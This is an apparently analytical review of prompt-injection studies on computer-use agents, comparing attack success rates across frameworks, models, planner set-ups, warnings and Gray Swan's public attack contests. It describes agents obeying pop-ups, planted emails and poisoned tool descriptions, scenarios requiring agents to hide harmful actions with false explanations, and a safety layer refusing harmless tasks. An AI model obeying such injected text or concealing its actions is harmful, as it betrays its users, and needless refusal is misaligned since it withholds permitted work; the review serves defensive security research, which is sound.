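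Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates in Anthropic's framework to the company's training against injections and to an extra layer of defence in the framework. The training can't explain the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the same training in both frameworks. The extra layer might, but it should then have helped with messages and emails too, and there is no sign that it did.

Email is the closest to a matched comparison. In both sets, the agent had to reply to emails in half the cases and summarise them in the other half, and more than half of the attacker's goals involved sending out private data. The two rates are almost identical, at 37.2% and 36.7%. The reversal on Messenger could be due to chance because the samples are so small. Claude finished the injected task in about six of 13 cases in one framework and two of ten in the other.

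The gap on the three pop-up sites is far too large to be due to chance, and it does not seem to be specific to Claude. Cao and colleagues ran five other models in Browser Use, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all five began the injected task in at least 94% of the pop-up cases. Something about the framework or its set of cases made these pop-ups work on every model tested. On Messenger, attempt rates varied widely by model, from 23% for Claude to 87% for Gemini.

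The user's request also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro began the injected task in 97% of cases when it was replying to emails, but in only 17% when it was summarising them. Sending private data by email is closer to the assigned task when the agent is already writing replies.

Three of the language models under test also scored the runs, by majority vote. Their verdicts matched human labels in 98 of 100 logs on whether the agent had begun the injected task, and in 95 on whether it had finished. An agent that uploaded a private file but failed to delete the original counted as not having finished, so some of the attacks counted as failures had still given the attacker the data.

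### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 in one framework

Cao and colleagues also ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Anthropic's framework, on the same 219 cases as its successor. This comparison is much better controlled, and the newer model did worse.

| Site | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: began / finished | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: began / finished |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.6% / 4.4% | 47.8% / 31.7% |
| Booking.com | 17.8% / 12.2% | 59.4% / 36.7% |
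| BBC News | 1.1% / 0.0% | 19.4% / 16.7% |
| Messenger | 53.9% / 51.3% | 59.0% / 46.2% |
| Email | 46.2% / 44.9% | 38.5% / 37.2% |
| All 219 cases | 15% / 13% | 43% / 30% |

The last row weights each site by its number of cases. Of the 219 cases, 180 are pop-ups on the shopping, travel and news sites, and the whole increase comes from them. For messages and emails, the newer model finished slightly fewer injected tasks than the older one.

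This rise came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet beginning nearly three times as many injected tasks as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In WASP, Evtimov and colleagues predicted that greater skill would produce a rise like this, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished a smaller share of the injected tasks it began, about 71% compared with 84%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the pop-ups as attacks and said so in 64% of the Booking.com cases, compared with 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

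RedTeamCUA found the opposite for the same two models with Anthropic's tools. The newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, began fewer injected tasks and finished more of those it began. The attacks differed, however. RedTeamCUA placed its injections as technical advice on a page that the user had told the agent to consult, while most of the injections in the other study were pop-ups that interrupted the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to be more careful than the older model about such advice and less careful about pop-ups, so neither study shows which model is harder to hijack in general.

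Placing the planted message or email last instead of first made the injection work better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse on 3.7.

### GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's kit and in OpenClaw

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, ran GPT-5.2 through the same tests and attacks in the OpenAI Agents SDK, a developer's kit, and in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can operate a computer. Their platform simulates more than 50 services in 14 domains, including Windows, macOS and a file system, and a program checks the state of the simulated service to see whether the attack worked. The agents reached the services through function calls, so the results are more comparable to AgentDojo's than to those of agents that use a screen and mouse.

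In the legal domain, the framework made almost no difference. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 66.2% of the time in OpenAI's kit and 65.0% in OpenClaw. The framework made more of a difference in the desktop domains. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Framework and model | File system | Windows | macOS |
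|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's kit, GPT-5.2 | 44.3% / 80.0% | 13.0% / 74.6% | 38.8% / 71.6% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 20.0% / 78.6% | 9.6% / 58.1% | 26.7% / 74.5% |
| OpenAI's kit, GPT-5.4 | 37.5% / 85.7% | 10.6% / 77.5% | 26.7% / 76.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 6.8% / 52.5% | 2.1% / 68.9% | 0.0% / 91.7% |
| OpenAI's kit, GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% / 61.7% | 14.7% / 67.9% | 18.3% / 12.0% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.1% / 57.6% | 5.6% / 67.3% | 0.0% / 33.1% |

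Moving GPT-5.2 to OpenClaw cut the attack success rate by 24 percentage points on the file system, 12 on macOS and 3 on Windows. On the file system and macOS, the agent did its ordinary work about equally well in both frameworks, so the lower rates there don't reflect a loss of ability. Over all 14 domains, the attack success rate fell from 46.7% to 35.6%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the order of actions explains part of this. OpenAI's kit and Google's equivalent tend to send several function calls in a batch, and agents in these frameworks often carried out the harmful action first and refused afterwards. OpenClaw makes one call at a time, so the model can look at each result before it continues. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by making the same framework send calls in batches and then one at a time.

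Another possible explanation is that the attacks were better suited to OpenAI's kit. The researchers had an automated attacker refine each attack, for up to ten rounds, until it worked on a stand-in agent such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's kit. They then used the successful attacks unchanged on every other agent. GPT-5.2 in the same kit is the agent most similar to that stand-in, so the attacks may have transferred to it more easily than to OpenClaw. If the attacks had been refined on OpenClaw instead, the gap might have narrowed or reversed.

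The study's results are hard to reconcile with its larger claim that the framework plays the dominant role in most agents' robustness. Chen and colleagues support the claim by noting that changing GPT-5.2's framework had an 11-point effect, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed by 7 points in OpenAI's kit. But within OpenClaw, replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 lowered the overall rate by 18 points, and the three models' rates on the file system ranged from 7% to 51%.

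Attacks that hide instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools succeeded 21% of the time in OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 and 63% of the time in Google's kit with Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers also credit OpenClaw with stronger safeguards against these attacks, but most of the gap is due to the different models, because OpenClaw's rate was 43% with GPT-5.2 and 64% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The OpenClaw figures call for some caution, because OpenClaw or the tests may have changed between runs. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from different developers, yet both have a rate of exactly 0% on macOS, and their coding rates are 8% and 10%, compared with 65% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed nearly every ordinary coding task, so a lack of skill can't explain its low rate there.

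These rates also include attacks that tampered with tool descriptions or with "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent loads to learn a procedure. Attacks through skills alone succeeded against GPT-5.4 83% of the time, compared with 22% for attacks placed only in emails, files and other content. The 22% figure is the relevant one for the kind of injection that computer-use agents encounter on the open web.

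### An agent that takes its orders from a planner

Some frameworks divide the work between a planner model, which breaks the user's request into subtasks, and an operator model, which carries them out on the screen. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a harmful outcome in 73.0% of their tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7% when it was the operator in CoAct-1, a framework of this kind. They counted a task as harmful if any of three runs ended in harm.

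The planner in that comparison was GPT-5, so the model changed as well as the framework. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the rate works out to 90.7%, which means most of the increase remains without GPT-5.

Most of the 300 tasks in the OS-Blind test set are not clear cases of injection. The user's request is always innocent, but the source of the harm varies. In 50 tasks, a pop-up interrupts the work with an instruction to click a button, which is an ordinary injection. In others, the user asks the agent to follow an email or a project's setup guide that an attacker has written. These cases are less clear because the user has asked the agent to follow the planted instructions, much as in RedTeamCUA. A third group has no planted instructions. For example, the agent exports a document marked confidential, signs a lease that nobody has read, or pastes abusive feedback into a student's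 essay.

Separating the pop-ups from the rest changes the picture.

| Set-up | Pop-ups (50 tasks) | All other tasks (250) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 94% | 69% |
| CoAct-1, GPT-5 as planner | 90% | 93% |
| CoAct-1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as planner | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 44% | 49% |

The rate fell slightly for pop-ups, so the whole increase comes from the other tasks, and more than half of it from phishing, malware and fraud. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already clicked on nearly every pop-up by itself, so the rate could hardly have risen, and the drop doesn't show that adding a planner is harmless where injections are concerned. A test with Opus 4.5 as the operator would have left more room for a change.

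In the full-task runs of RedTeamCUA, attacks succeeded more often on Opus 4.5 (83%) than on Sonnet 4.5 (60%). These pop-ups succeeded more often on Sonnet 4.5, and by a larger margin. In one task, both models were shown the same box with a message that a change to the desktop needed authorisation. Opus 4.5 described it as suspicious and used the real menu behind it, while Sonnet 4.5 treated it as a genuine security check and clicked.

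Ding and colleagues think the operator becomes less cautious because it no longer receives the user's original request. A model might detect warning signs in a request to unfreeze an account by following an emailed link, but there are far fewer in a subtask to click a certain button and type a certain line. The refusal counts are consistent with this explanation. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 74 of the 300 tasks in all three runs. In CoAct-1 with GPT-5 as planner, that number dropped to five, and nearly all the refusals came from the planner.

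To test the idea, the researchers took 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had always refused when working alone but never as an operator. They gave it each task again in three forms, without the rest of the framework.

| What Claude Sonnet 4.5 received | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|
| The user's original request | 27.9% |
| The planner's subtasks, joined into one list | 79.1% |
| A new request, which the model inferred from the subtasks | 86.1% |

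This is good evidence that the wording alone can stop the model from refusing, since the model, the screen and the task stayed the same. The third row also rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that a long list of steps is harder to refuse than a short request. But an inferred request may explicitly include downloading and running a script as something the user wants, when the original request was only for help with an email. The model could then be complying because the harmful step appears to come from the user.

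The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers chose the 43 tasks because the two set-ups had behaved in opposite ways on them, so results on them exaggerate the typical difference. The main comparison also favours the single agent a little, because it had 15 steps in which to do harm and CoAct-1 had up to 25. In addition, the language model that scored most of the runs was instructed to lean towards "unsafe" if CoAct-1's planner had ordered something harmful, even when the operator failed to do it. Neither the extra steps nor the scoring instruction can explain why the refusals disappeared.

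Refusals rose somewhat when subtasks were larger. On 80 tasks that had previously gone wrong in CoAct-1, the planner refused five when each subtask could last at most two steps, and 15 when it had to hand over the whole job at once. Writing out the full plan seems to have made the danger easier to see. In one case, the planner rewrote a request to follow a phishing email into an instruction to report it. Even when the planner handed over the whole job, the two models together refused only 17 of the 80 tasks.

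### Warnings in the standing instructions

The easiest change to a framework is to add a paragraph warning the model about injections. Such a warning nearly halved the attack success rate on RedTeamCUA's 50 selected tests. Cao and colleagues tried one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both of their frameworks and with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Browser Use. The rate fell on some sites and rose on others, and they found no significant effect overall.

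The wording of the two warnings doesn't explain the difference. VPI-Bench's warning gave much the same advice as RedTeamCUA's, but it was longer and specifically mentioned pop-ups, so it should have worked at least as well.

The choice of tests may explain some of this difference. In the tests that Liao and colleagues selected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate without the warning was 100%, so it could only fall. In Anthropic's framework on VPI-Bench, the same model's rates started between 17% and 46%, so it was already avoiding many of the attacks that a warning would help it notice. Messenger also had only 13 cases, so some apparent increases would be expected by chance. But low starting rates can't explain all of the difference, because the rates for pop-ups in Browser Use started near 100% and had about as much room to fall.

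The kind of injection probably matters too. RedTeamCUA's template is conspicuous and commanding, so a model that has just read a warning about such injections can recognize it. An injection written as a colleague's request for a file looks like the correspondence the user told the agent to answer, so a rule about following the user's intent doesn't clearly exclude it.

The benefit also depends on the model. Ding and colleagues added a warning on 50 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had got wrong in all three earlier runs.

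| Agent | Without the warning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 84% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 96% | 90% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 100% | 100% |

These tasks mix injections with other harms, and the warning covered both. Once warned, Opus 4.5 evidently could recognise half of the dangers. The two small open-weight models at the bottom gained little or nothing, perhaps because they can't tell a dangerous step from an ordinary one. The effect of a warning also varied between models in WASP, though not according to their ability. It halved GPT-4o's attempts and hardly affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so a developer can't assume that a warning tested on one model will protect another.

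### Open-weight agents that could not finish

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the filters or monitoring that a company might add to its own service. Early tests of agents built on these models found low attack success rates, but the reason is not very reassuring.

Cao and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS, an open-weight model trained to operate graphical interfaces. It began the injected task in 79% of the Amazon cases and 70% of the Messenger cases, but never finished it. It clicked in the wrong places and referred to buttons that weren't there. In one run, it read a message asking for the user's bank details and planned to look for the account number in its notes, but then opened the next message.

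Liao and colleagues left open-weight computer-use agents out of their main comparison because the strongest one they could obtain, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, had trouble reaching the right page, using the chat or opening files. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 38% of ordinary OSWorld tasks, compared with 29% for the open-weight OpenCUA-32B and 24% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

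Larger open-weight models that were not built for computer use did not have this problem in the browser. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, running in Browser Use, began nearly every injected task on the three pop-up sites and finished between 74% and 88% of them. GPT-5 finished 84% to 97% of the same tasks.

Meta SecAlign 70B, which Meta's researchers trained to ignore injections, attempted 52% of the injected tasks on RedTeamCUA's selected tests and completed 32%. Liao and colleagues did not report results for the underlying model without this training, so it is unclear how much the training helped. Some of the resistance may also be due to the test selection, because they chose tests whose attacks had succeeded against other agents.

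### Newer open-weight agents

By 2026, lack of skill protected open-weight agents much less. Ding and colleagues tested six agents trained for computer use by their developers: two sizes of EvoCUA, three of OpenCUA, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The agents clicked the trusting button in 92% to 100% of the pop-up tasks, and none explicitly refused any of the 300 tasks in all three runs. Across the whole set, their rates of harmful outcomes ranged from 94% to 99%.

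Clicking on a pop-up takes almost no skill, as the 2024 pop-up tests showed, and many of the other tasks only require the agent to do what the user asked. These rates therefore don't prove that the agents could carry out a long injected task. Some evidence suggests that they can carry out the injected tasks in VPI-Bench. A 2026 repeat of its computer-use cases found that attacks succeeded 52% of the time against EvoCUA-8B and 19% against UI-TARS-1.5-7B, even when the agents' instructions included a warning.

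Some attacks still failed because the agent wasn't capable enough to carry them out. OpenCUA-72B, the largest of the six models, did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter version on system-sabotage tasks. In one of these tasks, an email told it to turn off the firewall. It read the command correctly and opened a terminal, but a few steps later it was installing a media player instead. Ding and colleagues found no sign of safety concerns in its reasoning.

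In the desktop tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 ran in the same framework and were about equally good at ordinary file-system tasks, completing 58% and 53%. Attacks there succeeded 51% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 7% on GPT-5.5. The difference in skill is too small to explain that gap, so the open-weight model was probably much more willing to follow the injected instructions. On macOS, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed only a third of its ordinary tasks, so its 0% attack success rate is very weak evidence that it was unwilling to follow them.

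GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, completed 12% of its ordinary macOS tasks, but attacks succeeded in 18% of tests. General ability can be a misleading guide to the risk because some injected tasks are easier than the user's.

One advantage of open weights for defenders is that anyone running the model can read and change its reasoning. MirrorGuard, a safety framework that Ding and colleagues tested, checks the screen and the model's reasoning at each step and rewrites the reasoning if it detects a danger. They couldn't apply it to the Claude models, whose raw reasoning is not accessible. On the 50 hardest tasks, it lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's rate from 96% to 70% and EvoCUA-8B's from 100% to 24%, far more than a warning did. Part of that protection came from refusing too much. EvoCUA-8B with MirrorGuard refused 17 of 36 ordinary, harmless OSWorld tasks.

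## A public attack contest across thirteen models

Researchers wrote or generated nearly all the injections in the tests described so far. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, members of the public wrote them and competed for $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran the contest over three weeks in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants could adapt their injections to each model, which few of the earlier tests allowed, but only eight of the 41 scenarios involved computer use.

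Gray Swan (2025) had held a broader contest that spring, with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. That difference is a good reason to test indirect injection in a separate contest.

### What an attacker had to do

In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or smart-home controls, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a web page through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. For the computer-use scenarios, Gray Swan built simple sites, including a booking system and a dashboard for moderating content. The attacker's text appeared where an outsider could plausibly place it, such as in a sidebar or an advertisement.

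In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks: a program checked for the harmful action, and a language model checked the agent's final reply. The reply always had to conceal the planted instruction and the action, and some scenarios also required a false explanation, such as one that presented a destructive command as routine maintenance. Seven of the remaining scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

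In one computer-use scenario, the user asks for a single pack of coffee, and the attacker tries to make the agent order three packs without telling the user. Dziemian and colleagues describe a failed attempt in which the agent bought the single pack. Its reply revealed nothing suspicious, so the scoring model passed it, but the program detected that the agent had not chosen the three-pack. The scoring model did not receive the planted text, which lowers the risk that an injection would hijack it too.

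Concealment matters because users tend to read only the final reply. But counting only concealed actions leaves out some harm, such as when an agent pays a fraudulent invoice and then reports the payment.

Participants had information that a real attacker, such as a stranger posting on a website, would almost entirely lack. Each scenario began with a prewritten conversation that ran up to the point where the agent reads the planted text. Participants could read all of it, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. In the 2024 pop-up tests, attacks on websites seldom worked when the attacker didn't know the user's request.

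Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That is fair with respect to what the attacker knows, but the rates average in thousands of clumsy or experimental attempts, and an attacker who reuses proven text can succeed much more often.

The agent had one turn, in which it could take several actions. The planted text was already in front of it and the harmful action was usually short, so poor navigation was much less likely to stop a weak model from carrying out the attack than in WASP or RedTeamCUA's full tasks. The results therefore mainly test whether better models recognise injections, and provide little evidence on the rival prediction that better models will finish more of the injected tasks they begin.

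### Rates overall and for computer use

| | All settings | Tool use | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| All models | 3.2% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

These are shares of all attempts. The computer-use average covers ten models, because DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Meta SecAlign 70B cannot process images.

Dziemian and colleagues write that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Opus 4.5, but their figures show that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro also succeeded more often in computer use, at nearly twice the tool-use rate. These two models, at opposite ends of the ranking, were therefore both easier to hijack in computer use. The difference for Opus 4.5 could be chance, because its 1.1% attack success rate in computer use represents only about 20 successful attacks if it received its share of the attempts.

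Gemini also accounts for much of the 3.1% average. If participants spread their computer-use attempts evenly over the ten models, about half the successful attacks were against Gemini, and the other nine models averaged about 1.7%.

The published 95% interval for computer use, 2.96% to 3.31%, is narrow because the calculation treats all the attempts (about 38,000, judging by the interval's width) as independent. They came from a limited group of people working on the same eight scenarios, and a different set of eight could easily have produced an average well outside that interval.

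Coding had the lowest rate, 2.5%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be because they built the coding scenarios from real agents' logs, which resemble what models see in safety training. If so, the rates on the mock websites may overstate how often the same attacks would work on real ones.

The concealment rule also affects how far apart the models appear. Dividing a model's published rate by the share of its harmful actions that also passed the reply check gives a rough estimate of how often it took the harmful action, whether or not its reply passed.

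| Model | Published rate | Share of harmful actions with a passing reply | Harmful action, whatever the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |

Haiku's published rate is 2.6 times Opus's, but Haiku took the harmful action only about 1.5 times as often. So much of Opus 4.5's advantage over the smaller Claude models comes from what it tells the user after acting. A reply that reveals the action gives the user a chance to undo the damage, but the attacker has still hijacked the agent.

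The last column is approximate, because nine scenarios used only one of the checks. It is probably also too low, because Gray Swan scored only the attacks that participants chose to submit, and participants had little reason to submit an attack if they saw the agent take the harmful action and then admit it. The undercount would be largest for models that often admit harmful actions, such as Opus 4.5.

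### Capability and resistance

To see whether more capable models were harder to hijack, Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's overall attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Models with higher scores tended to have lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.31). If capability and resistance were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would still produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time (p = 0.3).

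Thirteen models are too few to establish that "Smarter ≠ safer", the summary of the result in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). By the standard formula, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with a strong tendency for more capable models to resist better, no relation, or a weak tendency for them to resist worse. Reliably detecting a true correlation of −0.31 would take about 80 models.

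The 13 models are also not independent. They come from nine developers, and three are Claude models that presumably share much of their training. With so few models, a single one can shift the result considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, has a high science score and the highest attack success rate, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

GPQA Diamond is a doubtful measure of skill with computers because answering its questions involves no screen, mouse or sequence of actions. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score around 85%, yet Kimi K2 cannot see screenshots. A test of desktop tasks such as OSWorld would be a closer measure, at least for the ten models that can take it. Other organisations also produced the GPQA Diamond scores, so a model may have used extended reasoning on that test but not during the attack contest.

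Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which had similar science scores but rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. That comparison exaggerates the gap because Gemini's rate includes computer use, its worst setting, and Kimi's does not.

The clustering by developer is better evidence that training matters. All three Claude models had rates of 1.3% or lower, and the GPT-5 models were also well below most of the rest. Claude models did best in the spring contest too, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was small and already old, according to The Decoder. But nobody varied the training while holding the rest of the model constant, so its effect is only inferred. Training against injections also didn't guarantee a good result. SecAlign 70B had such training, yet participants' attacks on it supplied 217 successful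 attacks for a later experiment, compared with 44 for Opus 4.5.

Within the Claude family, attack success rates fell with model size, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Haiku ran with extended reasoning and the other two without it. If reasoning helps a model resist attacks, Haiku would have compared less well if all three had used the same setting. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored higher than Nova 1 Premier on the science questions and also had a lower attack success rate.

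Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 ranked in the opposite order on RedTeamCUA's full tasks. Those tasks favored whichever agent was worse at finding the injected page and carrying out the action, and the contest largely removed that advantage. The different attack texts may explain the reversal just as much. The OS-Blind pop-ups, which also required little skill from the agent, produced the same order as the contest.

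### Moving attacks from one model to another

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran all of them on the 13 models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked against.

| Model originally beaten | Attacks | Worked on Claude Opus 4.5 | Worked on other models |
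|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that work on the most resistant model apparently work on most others too, but attacks that work on a weak model seldom work on a strong one. CAISI draws the same conclusion from the data. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the attacks on Opus 4.5 exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

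A simpler explanation may be that the scenarios were easy. The 44 attacks come from the minority of scenarios in which any attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded, and those were probably easy for attackers whatever the model. An ordinary attack might have worked on the other models there just as often. Comparing attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 with attacks that failed against it, within the same scenarios, would separate the effect of the attack text from the ease of the scenario. Participants also reused text that had worked on one model against others, so some of the attacks were in effect developed on several models.

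Each percentage in the 44–81% range is based on only 44 attacks, so it could be off by about 15 points. Models that cannot process images faced 2,449 of the experiment's 2,679 attacks, so only the remaining 230, or 9%, came from computer-use scenarios.

Across the whole set, 53% of attacks worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the contest because every attack in the set had already succeeded at least once.

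Only 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to 2.5 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, since the set includes 344 attacks that participants had developed on it and none developed on its successor. But even if all 344 worked again, 37% of the other attacks must also have worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the improvement is real for this set of attacks. However, nobody adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro, and CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that adapting attacks to a model can make a large difference.

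Kimi K2 is the only model that Dziemian and colleagues tested both with and without extended reasoning. The attacks succeeded against it 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. The benefit of reasoning may be larger than five points, because the set includes 211 attacks that had already succeeded against the reasoning version.

### Who attacked, and how often

Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates. Participants saw the models under random names, so they could not target a particular developer's models. But participants varied widely in skill and effort. The 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts and had about the same share of the successes.

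One participant's template presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If that participant had not entered, several models might have looked noticeably safer.

The choice of model mattered more than the attack strategy. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, whose success rates ranged from 1.6% for emotional appeals to 4.3% for text that imitates the model's own reasoning. That is less than a threefold difference, compared with 17-fold between models. Most attempts combined several strategies, which makes the strategies look more alike than they are. The attempts that imitated reasoning were mostly made against models with extended reasoning switched off, so their success may not carry over to agents that reason before they act.

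Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate during the contest, which Dziemian takes as a sign that more effort always produces more successful attacks. But the totals include many successes in scenarios where an earlier attack had already worked, and a reworded attack counted as a new success. The total for Opus 4.5 kept growing even though no attack succeeded against it in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

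The rates are also lower because they count every attempt, including those never submitted for scoring. Participants could try a text and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it, and they submitted about 68,000 of their 272,000 attempts. As a share of submissions, the overall success rate is 12.8% instead of 3.2%. The 3.2% figure is closer to the experience of someone experimenting without a plan. The 12.8% figure overstates how often a first try works, because participants had already discarded most of their failures. Neither figure estimates how often text planted on the open web would hijack an agent.

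Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off any filters they normally run around their models. The results therefore compare the models alone. Users get products with the safeguards on, and those safeguards made a large difference for Operator.

Some of the organisations involved had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and its models did best. The paper has authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta but none from Google, whose model did worst. Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring for AI agents. The random names and the two government institutes' involvement make deliberate bias unlikely, and Gray Swan has published the scenarios and scoring software, so others can check the method. The choice of scenarios could still have favoured developers who had trained against similar ones.

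### Later rounds

Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The scenarios again include computer use. Separate computer-use rates from these rounds are hard to find. Developers' system cards also report scores on Gray Swan's injection benchmarks.

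In October 2026 Gray Swan opened a larger contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, participants attacked agents in the frameworks that developers use in their products. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all models on the public platform now run with guardrails. The guardrails make the contest more realistic but harder to compare with the 2025 one, because a lower attack success rate could come from them rather than from a more resistant model.

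The pool of attackers has changed too. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than tricking chatbots did, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. If the strongest attackers leave, success rates will fall even for a model that has not improved.

Models still differed widely in Hazard Hunt, a newer, separate contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026 with 24 models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports success rates per attempt from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, but the published summary does not specify how much of the contest involved injections or computer use.

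## Developers' own tests of successive models

Developers also test their own models before release, and Anthropic publishes separate figures for computer use, which was only a small part of the public contest. With extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single injection attempt had a 17.8% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By September the figure for Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.07%. Much of that improvement is probably real, but the two numbers come from different reports, and these rates can change a lot with the test. For example, Anthropic has published rates of 0.56%, 2.68% and 91% for the same model on the same set of 40 coding scenarios.

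### An automated attacker with 200 attempts

Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a computer-use test in which the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan. Shade searches for wordings that work, improves through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and draws on the insights of human attackers. It makes 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

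The test conditions deliberately favour the attacker, which can practise on the scenarios used in the test. A real attacker seldom knows the target's set-up that well, and every extra attempt raises the risk of detection.

The table gives the July results with extended thinking on. The safeguards here are injection detectors, which Anthropic calls probes.

| Model | No safeguards: attempts / scenarios | With injection detectors: attempts / scenarios |
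|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% / 7 of 14 | 5.11% / 8 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% / 4 of 14 | 1.46% / 4 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% / 4 of 14 | 0.46% / 3 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% / 1 of 14 | 0.25% / 1 of 14 |

Injection attempts succeeded about a thirteenth as often against Opus 5 as against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and Shade succeeded in one scenario instead of seven.

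Opus 5's 0.54% amounts to about 15 successful attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Shade succeeded in about 7.5% of its attempts at that scenario and in none of its 2,600 attempts at the other 13, so the overall average describes neither result well. Fourteen scenarios is also a very small sample. The share of scenarios with a successful attack, one in 14, has a 95% interval of 1% to 31%, so a different set could have made Opus 5 look considerably worse.

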